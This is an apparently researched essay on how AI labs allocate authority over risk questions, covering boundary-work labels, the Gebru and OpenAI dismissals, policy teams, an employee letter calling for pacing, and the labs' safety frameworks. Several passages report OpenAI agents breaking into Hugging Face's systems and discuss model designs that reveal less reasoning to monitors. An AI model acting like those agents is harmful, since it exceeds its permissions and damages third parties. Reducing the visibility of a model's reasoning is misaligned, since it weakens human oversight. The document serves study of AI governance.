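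Health physicists and biosafety officers both told researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, which irritated people carrying chemicals and glassware. The health physicists heard the complaints in person, sympathized and kept checking the doors. The biosafety officers raised the matter at annual inspections and did not know how unpopular the rule was. Researchers complained to administrators about the biosafety officers' rule, and the administrators asked which regulation required it. The officers had relied on their professional judgment and could not cite one, so the university dropped their rule.

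Huising recorded seven complaints about the health physicists' practices, and the physicists resolved them all inside the laboratories. Of 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, 11 reached managers. The university was already trying to move routine compliance work to academic departments, and the complaints gave managers a reason to make the officers write down their procedures. Departments could then take over much of the work. Huising says the health physicists had built "relational authority", the ability to get people to comply voluntarily.

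Her findings cast some doubt on the idea that groups gain status by passing dirty work to others. A trust-and-safety team that stops reading abusive conversations may look more expert to executives but lose the knowledge that made its advice useful. But the health physicists could ultimately withhold a license, so their favors added to power they already had. Responsible-AI staff without that power may do just as many favors and still have little influence.

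Solving problems quietly is also riskier in an AI lab. The health physicists' informal corrections spared researchers embarrassment and left no official record. If a lab corrects a model's dangerous behavior this way, the team training the next model may not learn about it. The complaints show which group kept researchers' cooperation, but a laboratory with few complaints is not necessarily safe.

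### When groups avoid responsibility

Some of the professionals interviewed by McCormack and colleagues described departments that did not want responsibility for making sure their own use of AI followed the rules, and thought another department should handle it. They were particularly reluctant to maintain compliance documents, which they saw as an administrative distraction from their main goals. Abbott's theory, by contrast, leads one to expect that groups will compete for work. The study reports such avoidance only "in some cases" and identifies none of the employers as an AI lab, so it cannot show how common it is in labs. But ten of the 15 participants saw a need for clearer lines of responsibility.

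A group has reason to avoid taking on a task when it would take the blame for a failure without controlling the product that caused it, or when the work does not count toward the goals managers judge it by. In an AI lab, several teams might therefore compete to set a risk threshold while none volunteers to keep the records showing that the company applied it.

Some ethics staff advise on products but avoid making the final decision. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed thought they lacked the background to make the final choice between ethical concerns and other product goals. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide. Some held this view because they knew they did not own the product, though several seemed to think the advisory role was the right one for them.

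A group may accept unwanted work if it comes with something useful. When Eastern's managers took the disposal of biologically contaminated needles and broken glass away from the biosafety officers, the health physicists agreed to do it in exchange for more staff and money. Paperwork can also be worth taking on for the information it contains. Ahlawat and colleagues found that technology companies often had poor records of their machine-learning models, and that sometimes nobody fully understood a model because its developers had left. The ethics staff who catalogued these models learned where the company used each one, what data it used and who was responsible for it, which helped them decide what to investigate next.

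## Boundary-work and labels in disputes over AI risk

A product manager who dislikes a safety team's finding can criticize the evidence, for instance by saying that a test of only 40 software flaws is too small. The manager can also criticize the team, by saying its members expect disaster and will see it in any result. The second argument is what the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called boundary-work, which means arguing about who or what counts as legitimate expertise in order to gain or protect authority.

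### Gieryn's three forms

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), Gieryn studied how scientists described science when they had something to gain, and set aside the philosophical question of what science is. He found that these descriptions served three purposes.

One use of boundary-work was to expand scientists' authority. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall wanted more public support for science, whose competitors included religion and practical engineering. He stressed that science was useful and based on observation when he compared scientists with the clergy, but that it was theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he compared them with engineers. Both descriptions were partly true, and he chose whichever one excluded the rival from science.

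Scientists also used boundary-work to expel rivals. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists claimed they could read people's character from the shape of their skulls and called this a science. Their opponents accused them of relying on popular opinion over expert judgment and helped keep them out of university posts and scientific meetings.

The third purpose was to protect autonomy. In 1982 American officials feared that open research was helping the Soviet military. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that very little of the leakage came from universities. Gieryn observed that scientists could separate basic research from its technological uses to avoid controls, then connect the two again to seek funding.

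Boundary-work targets the people making a claim, whereas ordinary disagreement about evidence targets the claim's support. Dismissing testers as alarmists is boundary-work, but objecting that 40 flaws are too few is not, because that objection would apply whoever had run the test. An argument about a person can still be reasonable, since a tester's record and financial interests affect how far others should trust the result. It can also be correct. Opponents of phrenology were right that it was bad anatomy, and they still gained from saying so. Calling an argument boundary-work therefore describes what it does for the speaker's authority, not whether it is true or sincere.

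Some disputes that look like boundary-work are about method. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, criticizes benchmarks that treat a model as an isolated predictor and argues for studying the model together with the people and institutions around it. A responsible-AI researcher who holds this view may reject an engineer's benchmark score without doubting the engineer's competence.

The scientists Gieryn studied could call their rivals unscientific. That is harder in an AI lab, where alignment and capability researchers often have the same training, so their labels for one another tend to attack judgment or motive instead.

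### Labels used against safety staff

"Doomer" means someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Investors, executives and officials who favor faster development use the word most, although some worried researchers jokingly apply it to themselves. It implies a pessimism that no evidence could change. The word is fair for a person who thinks disaster is the likely outcome, but people use it much more loosely. Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, wrote while he worked there that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans, in a post that thezvi reproduces. Someone can hold that alarming estimate and still expect humanity to survive.

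"Decel", short for decelerationist, comes from supporters of effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible. It implies hostility to technology in general. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen drew a similar boundary in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which lists "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology. Taken literally, "decel" fits some lab staff. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of them worked at OpenAI. The signatories build AI for a living, so they are unlikely to be hostile to technology in general. They called their proposal "pacing", a term that Wang coined. This is also a label, and it flatters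 them by suggesting a runner's control over speed more than a wish to stop. By September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted the term.

"Safetyist" derives from "safetyism", which Greg Lukianoff and Jonathan Haidt used in *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018) for a culture that puts safety above every other value. Critics of AI restrictions apply it to people who they think never consider the downsides of caution, and they mean it as a charge of poor judgment more than bad faith. One test is to ask a reviewer what evidence would persuade them to approve a release, since the label fits a reviewer who cannot name any.

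Journalists who sympathize with safety staff can also make them sound less expert. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how Meta, Google and Twitter hired "idealistic workers" to build safeguards into their products. The phrase is a compliment to the workers' values, but a manager could easily use it to suggest that they know little about the business.

A government lawyer can dismiss fears of runaway AI while treating the harm as serious. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack by its agents on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. If the attack was ordinary corporate carelessness,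 a prosecutor has the expertise to judge it without a theory of alignment. But the complaint later relies on the authority of current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of an irreversible loss of control, to support its claim that the risk was real.

### Labels used by safety and ethics staff

Safety staff also label their opponents, usually by attributing a commercial motive to them. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported. "Shiny" suggests that product staff are easily dazzled and that what they make is trivial. Leike also said that his team was short of the computing power OpenAI had promised it, a claim that someone with the records could check. In an open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued more soberly that AI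 companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). This describes the companies' position fairly and is a reason to check their safety claims, but it cannot show that any particular claim is false. Safety staff have interests as well, since a larger risk justifies a larger team.

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. To call a company's work safetywashing is to accuse the company of deception. The correlations Ren and colleagues report between benchmark scores and general ability can show that a benchmark measures safety poorly, but not that anybody meant to mislead. The accusation is strongest when a company advertised a score as evidence of safety despite knowing that it mainly tracked ability.

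"Hype" implies that someone is exaggerating for money or attention. Researchers in AI ethics apply the word to companies' sales claims and to safety researchers' warnings of superhuman AI, which can serve as advertising for the companies' products. The word is fair when a specific claim goes beyond its evidence. Dismissing AI capabilities as hype in general is less reliable, because a capability dismissed one year may be documented in a system card the next.

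Staff on both sides use "near-term" and "long-term" to separate harms such as discrimination from harms such as loss of control. "Long-term" suggests speculation and "near-term" can suggest small, though both terms sound neutral. In March 2023 an open letter asked labs to pause the training of their largest models for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter's hypothetical risks were the concern of a "dangerous ideology" that ignored the harm AI was already doing. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone had argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the two terms conflate several differences, including how soon a harm might occur, how certain it is and how extreme. Events have since made the terms less accurate. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and the employees cited in California's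 complaint expect the danger "in the very near term".

### Google and Timnit Gebru

Gebru had been on the losing side of a dispute about legitimate expertise at Google. She was a computer scientist known for studying racial and gender bias in face-analysis software, and she led the company's Ethical AI team with Mitchell. In 2020 the two wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Bender and others. The paper argues that ever-larger language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from the web text they are trained on, and produce fluent writing that readers may mistake for understanding. Google was building such models. In November its managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper from a conference or remove the Google employees' names.

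Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff in an email that the paper was submitted for internal review only a day before the conference deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. He said the reviewers then found that it ignored relevant research, including work on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias, so it "didn't meet our bar for publication". According to Dean, Gebru demanded to know whom the company had consulted and what each person had said, and wrote that she would otherwise leave by an agreed date. Google accepted what it called her resignation.

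Gebru said she had not resigned. By her account, she had set out conditions for staying and offered to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, but Google dismissed her immediately. Google cited an email she had sent to an internal group for women and their allies. In it, she criticized the company's treatment of minority staff and its handling of her paper. She regarded the order to withdraw the paper as censorship.

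Dean's criticism had some merit. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, calculated that Gebru's paper had cited a published estimate of the emissions from developing one model that was about 88 times too high. But authors usually correct an error or a missing reference by revising the paper, and the conference's reviewers accepted this one. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said that internal reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. Gebru's colleagues added that reviewers often received papers a day or less before a deadline. Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" in 2020 and had told some researchers to strike a positive tone in their papers.

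If Google was honestly enforcing a standard of scholarship, its records should show that managers withdrew other papers for similar omissions, including papers that flattered its products, and that they offered the authors a chance to revise. Google has not published such a comparison or the reviewers' comments. The public evidence suggests that the company used a scholarly standard to control an inconvenient argument, which resembles Gieryn's second form. That evidence is weaker on why Gebru's employment ended. Managers might have accepted an ultimatum from any employee, and her email to colleagues gave them another reason to end her employment.

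### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

The dispute at OpenAI concerned the researchers' conduct, and the company praised their work while defending their dismissal. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all helped write a 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. In the summer of 2026, some AI-company staff discussed new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one.

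OpenAI had meanwhile let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR hired Greenblatt to help. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR, worried that METR would see too little.

On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". The company began a leak investigation, and its security officers asked Korbak, Wang, Balesni and others to meet with them. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in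 separate meetings held at the same hour. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to October 1.

The table lists the reasons the three say they heard, and their replies, as given in the open letter by Korbak and colleagues, the Journal's report, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason reported | Reply |
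|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Contact with METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He checked with his managers, had permission to talk to Greenblatt, and removed sensitive details from what he shared |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

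All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company or being the source for The Information's article, and Greenblatt denies leaking to reporters. They say they acted "within the working norms of the time". Korbak said OpenAI put nothing in writing. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believes the real reason for his firing was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", though The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that part of him later wished they had resulted only from tired people running an investigation badly.

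OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express, described a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter covered. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. It told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company did not object to Wang's email access in itself. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations to admit outside auditors, keep models monitorable and protect open discussion.

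The public does not know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, or what the relevant policies said at the time. The letter also mentions rumors about a shared board-level memo, which the three say OpenAI never raised with them. A company has good reason to keep personnel matters private, but that does not explain why it would withhold the details from the dismissed employees themselves, if their account is right. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 29 twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

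Security staff and safety researchers classified the same behavior differently. Disappearing messages to an outsider look like destroyed evidence to an investigator looking for a leak, but Korbak called them a "basic security best practice". In their letter, the researchers also claim authority for safety staff, writing that they "see risks before anyone else" and need close contact with outside experts. If OpenAI accepts that claim, it has to let safety staff judge much of what they can safely discuss. If security staff make that judgment instead, they can limit what safety researchers learn from outsiders without disputing any findings.

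Several facts favor OpenAI's account. Model designs are valuable secrets, and Anthropic also excludes them from what its employees may share with METR. The three had publicly criticized AI development before losing their jobs. Korbak had even posted that he was glad to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. A single honest investigation could also have led to the different allegations against them.

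But a search for one offense can turn up others, and few employees could hand over their phone and email without revealing some breach of policy. So it matters whom OpenAI searched as well as what it found. The investigators called in other employees too, and if some of them had also used Signal and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. Its earlier dismissals do not settle whether it enforces its rules on leaks consistently or mainly against safety staff. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that in 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on its superalignment team, over alleged leaks. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner maintained that the document he was accused of leaking contained nothing confidential, and that OpenAI had told him he would have kept his job if he had not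 sent the board a memo about poor security. To judge whether enforcement is consistent, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI treats capability researchers who break the same rules.

An independent reviewer could check much of this without publishing any secrets. Wang's requests to have her email access removed and Balesni's permission to speak to Greenblatt should have left records. The reviewer could compare the policies in force that summer with what each researcher did, and with the penalties for similar conduct in other departments. If the rules were clear and OpenAI applied them evenly, the dismissals were enforcement, even if some executives welcomed them. If the rules were vague and the company punished only its critics, the dismissals were boundary-work of Gieryn's third kind, which protected the company from outside scrutiny.

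OpenAI has since made part of the rule explicit. Under its November terms for outside assessors from Apollo Research, an employee who is not on an approved list cannot have a substantive conversation with the assessors until they have informed OpenAI, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The terms clarify the current rule for staff, but they are not evidence of what the rule was in September.

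## Policy and government-affairs teams as claimants to risk questions

The disputes over Gebru's paper and the OpenAI researchers' messages both concerned what employees may tell outsiders. Policy staff have a standing claim to a say in that question, because they speak to governments for the company and have to defend what its employees publish. But "policy" covers two kinds of work with different aims, and the people doing each can disagree about what the company should say about risk.

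### Policy research and government affairs

Policy researchers study what rules or preparations AI requires, including how a government could check a lab's safety tests. They publish papers that they want other experts to find sound. Government-affairs staff advance the company's position by meeting legislators and regulators, commenting on bills and preparing executives to testify. A policy researcher who concludes that the law should restrict the employer may have done excellent work, but a lobbyist who told a senator so without the company's agreement would be in trouble.

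Research and government-affairs teams compete over risk questions because outsiders seldom distinguish between them. In a hypothetical case, a lab's researcher drafts a paper which finds that companies' own tests miss a fifth of the dangerous abilities that outside testers detect, and recommends compulsory outside testing. A month earlier, the lab's lobbyists told a Senate committee that voluntary testing works. The researcher thinks the finding needs peer review, but the lobbyists regard the paper as a company statement that contradicts what they told the committee, and want to delay or reword it. Their concern is reasonable, because a senator would quote the paper as the lab's own admission.

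Labs handle such conflicts largely through publication review, as Google did with Gebru's paper. Some review is unavoidable, if only to protect trade secrets and avoid publishing instructions for weapons. It may also protect the company's political interests, depending on the reviewers, whose identities outsiders rarely learn.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance research at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, claimed that the company's "communications and lobbying wings" had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He also described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate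 about risk crucial. The spokesperson did not say who reviews papers, and Kokotajlo did not name a paper that lobbyists had blocked.

Kokotajlo also clashed openly with OpenAI over legislation. In August 2024 he and a former colleague, William Saunders, told the sponsor of a California safety bill that OpenAI's complaints about it "do not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo said the plan in 2022 had been for labs to study long-term dangers and make voluntary commitments that legislators could use as a template. By his account, OpenAI's policy research was supposed to help prepare for laws, and the company betrayed that plan by opposing the bill.

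### Miles Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years as a policy researcher there. He had led Policy Research and then AGI Readiness, a team that studied whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI, and he advised executives and the board. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red-teaming program and driving its first several system cards. Policy researchers therefore helped create practices that now belong mainly to safety staff.

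Brundage gave three reasons for leaving OpenAI and could not say which mattered most. First, he had too little time for research he considered important, and he found it hard to publish on all his subjects because OpenAI had become so prominent and so many people reviewed its output. Second, he wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, because he thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Third, he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do, and believed he could do more from outside to help the world prepare for AI.

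He thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits on publishing and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own, but he said "the constraints have become too much". He did not accuse lobbyists of censoring him. He also encouraged the colleagues he was leaving to speak up, and told them that people usually overestimate the negative consequences of raising concerns.

Others read more into his departure. The newsletter post *OpenAI is nothing without its people*, by a freelance journalist, quotes a commenter who inferred that executives had stopped listening, since Brundage would surely have had more advice to give. The post also suggests that Brundage might have softened his criticism to avoid deterring other safety-minded people from joining OpenAI. There is no direct evidence for either theory, and Brundage's own post is also consistent with an amicable exit.

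Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, offered an explanation closer to Abbott's. Brundage had once worked on safety-testing methods and current questions of national and international governance, but his job had narrowed to preparing for AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI had hired people with experience in government and politics. Anna Makanju, a former national security official in the Obama administration, led its early outreach to governments. Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative, became vice president of global affairs. Ronnie Chatterji, a former chief economist at the Commerce Department, became OpenAI's chief economist. Meyer speculated that Brundage finally decided to leave because he lost the economics team to Chatterji, but Brundage did not give that as a reason.

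OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The team's economic researchers, whom Pamela Mishkin had led, moved under Chatterji. OpenAI distributed the rest of the staff among other teams, and Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam to move some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. The reorganization preserved some of the work but removed the group responsible for readiness as a whole. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on dangerous-capability tests and the governance of AI agents, left soon afterwards and wrote that she could not see a place to continue that kind of research at OpenAI.

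OpenAI said independent research would give Brundage an impact "on a wider scale". It also offered him funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and assured him it would not review his work before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence. The offer suggests the earlier limits were due in large part to OpenAI's name being on his papers, although they may also have been due to secrets that an employee knows and an outsider with early access does not.

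### The economic research group

A year later, OpenAI's economic researchers were involved in a similar dispute. In late 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four unnamed people who said the company had become more hesitant to publish research on AI's possible economic harms. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from the team. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left, had concluded that it was difficult to publish high-quality research there. The sources said his parting message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

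Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo to staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. He argued that a leading AI company has to take responsibility for outcomes. OpenAI told WIRED that it had hired a chief economist and widened its economic research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society.

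Kwon's argument has some force, because a company that predicts job losses from its own product and does nothing about them looks irresponsible. But an economist can measure a fall in hiring without knowing how to reverse it, and if the company must have a remedy before it publishes, bad news will take longer to appear than good news. Having the team study more subjects does not answer the complaint, since the dispute was about which results OpenAI would release.

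The evidence is limited because Cunningham declined to comment and later accounts, such as eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, repeat the same reporting. A list of proposed economics papers, with their main findings and the time each spent in review, would show whether OpenAI treated unwelcome results differently.

### Anthropic's division of the work

In March 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, which brought three research teams together. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what models can do, including in cyberattacks. Societal Impacts studies how people use the models, and Economic Research tracks their effects on jobs and the wider economy. Jack Clark, a co-founder who had previously run the company's policy work, took charge of the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. Anthropic kept its public policy team separate.

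The Institute covers subjects close to those Brundage's teams once covered at OpenAI. Under Anthropic's structure, the researchers have a leader who does not also have to get a bill passed or defeated, and their group is large enough to defend its own agenda. But Clark is a co-founder with a large interest in the company's success, and it is not clear from the formal separation who can delay a paper.

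Anthropic also supports regulation of frontier models, so an alarming result from the red team often helps its lobbyists. A better test of the Institute's independence would be whether it publishes results that weaken the company's case for regulation, such as a finding that a danger it had warned about was small.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 lab employees appealed to the government themselves. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The programmer akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatures on July 28, the day the letter appeared. That copy has 1,134 signatures,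 267 of them anonymous.

The table combines Andrew Trask's count, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, with the company responses reported by thezvi and by Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The percentages are rough because Trask took the size of each workforce from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures on July 28 | Some senior signers | Company's response |
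|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 (9.8% of staff) | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jack Clark, Head of Public Benefit | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 350 (3.3%) | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer | Said that AI might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it |
| Google | 199 (1.9%) | Anca Dragan, vice president for AI safety and alignment | No immediate comment |
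| Meta | Not in the count | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist; Summer Yue, director of alignment and risk | Declined to comment |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the former head of policy signed the letter, and the company pointed out that it had called for such tools in its own research a month earlier. The letter therefore did not bypass the policy team or change its position.

The position at OpenAI is less clear. Altman said in a podcast on the day of the letter that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, wrote that the company had already said decisions about pace belonged to democratic processes and not to individual labs. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of Strategic Futures, also signed, so the signers included people who work on policy. The staff therefore seem to have pushed OpenAI to commit itself sooner and more publicly, without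 reversing its view. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* reported that Altman was due to meet senior White House officials that same week. OpenAI would have found it hard to tell them that the concern was exaggerated, because its own chief scientist had signed the letter.

The best evidence that staff went around the official channel comes from Google and Meta, where senior scientists and safety leaders addressed the government while their employers took no public position that day. But nobody has published a record of whether any company's government-affairs staff saw the text beforehand.

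The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two outside nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter. Jasmine Wang, who coined the term "pacing", was an intern on OpenAI's policy research team in 2019, according to Korbak and colleagues.

The letter also required the kind of compromise that lobbyists routinely make. Achiam signed but hoped the resulting rules would not be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be necessary. To keep such people together, the letter referred to "emerging risks" without defining them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction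 from AI, objected that the public would take the phrase to mean today's security failures, while many signers meant the end of humanity. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity was worth accepting to get so many signatures.

Company policy staff then had to turn a broad request into proposals. On September 15 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes it as a self-regulatory organization modeled on the one that oversees American brokers. A week later, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI's Global Affairs department called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents, and argued that the United States should lead.

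These proposals may not have come from the letter. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already called for an international standards body, and Altman had endorsed the idea. A government-backed effort to build brakes is also considerably different from an industry body that sets standards for its own members. Policy staff who choose between such designs can influence the result more than the thousand people who signed the letter.

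### How much authority policy staff should have

The best argument for giving policy staff authority over statements about risk is that they know the law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the letter, said that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break competition law even if they mean well, and a machine-learning researcher is unlikely to know which agreements are legal.

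Policy staff also answer for public commitments. If a researcher writes that the company will stop training under certain conditions, regulators may treat the sentence as a promise, and the policy team will have to explain any breach. By the summer of 2026, the US government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A careless public claim about a model's abilities could have affected the companies' negotiations with the government.

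The case against giving government-affairs staff authority over risk questions is that companies judge them by how well they serve the company's interests. A lobbyist succeeds when a costly bill fails or an official approves a release, and research that supports the bill makes both harder. An honest lobbyist can still find more faults in that research than in a paper with a convenient conclusion. Critics can make the same objection to the letter's signers, because many of them own shares in companies that might gain from rules that slow their rivals.

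Policy staff know the law, which is a good reason for them to approve a lab's promises and official positions, but it doesn't make them better judges of whether an experiment or an economic estimate is right. A lab could let them comment on a research paper and correct legal errors, while research leaders decide whether to publish. In Abbott's terms, this would be an advisory settlement. It would still depend on executives, who could side with the policy staff whenever a finding might hurt the lab.

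Brundage's solution was to do more policy research outside the labs, where an employer couldn't veto it. He expected to lose access to information about the newest systems, but thought enough was public to justify urgency. The attack on Hugging Face exposed a weakness in that plan, because one of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. An independent researcher could have learned about it only from OpenAI, a leak or Hugging Face.

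## Roles and committees that allocate authority over risk

A staff group's say over a risk depends partly on the roles and committees its company sets up. The labs describe some of these in their safety frameworks, which give different people the power to run tests, interpret the results, recommend a course of action, make the decision and reverse it.

The table compares six companies, using OpenAI's framework from April 2025, Anthropic's policy as rewritten in February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025 version), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025 version). Companies revise these documents often, so some details may have changed.

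| Company | Who tests | Who interprets the result | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Who receives information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, sometimes with outside testers | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board | Board's Safety and Security Committee; employees who ask for a summary |
| Anthropic | Staff | Staff who prepare the Risk Report | Staff, with outside review of some reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; for some reports, also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board, through its general authority | Board, Trust and the public, with some redactions |
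| Google DeepMind | Staff | Staff, using preset alert thresholds | Staff who write a response plan or safety case | One or more internal councils | Not specified | Government authorities, for some serious risks |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with experts | Those teams and reviewers from several departments | The same reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Staff, with outside experts where appropriate | Staff who assign a risk level | Staff who make a written case for release | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not specified | Board and internal auditors, through general oversight |
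| xAI | Staff | A "risk owner" for each area | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Law enforcement, if a threat is imminent |

"Not specified" means that xAI's framework doesn't name who decides when to release a model, though somebody at the company obviously does. Some of the differences probably come from corporate structure. OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation and Anthropic has a trust, so both can give a role to a body outside management. Google, Meta and Microsoft added frontier risks to the work of their existing legal, privacy and audit departments.

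Meta's reviewers have what Abbott called an advisory settlement, in which they advise and a leadership team decides whether to approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Microsoft comes closer to giving its governance function full jurisdiction, since the executives who run it make the final decision, though their independence depends on what else they manage. xAI's risk owners have a division of labor by subject, with separate owners for areas such as weapons and loss of control. The framework leaves open who would settle a disagreement between two owners about the same model.

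### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI announced the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), the preparedness team would test models, write reports, and send recommendations to the group and company leadership, and the board could veto the resulting decisions. A scoring rule limited everyone's discretion. OpenAI rated each risk at one of four levels and could release a model only if the rating with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower.

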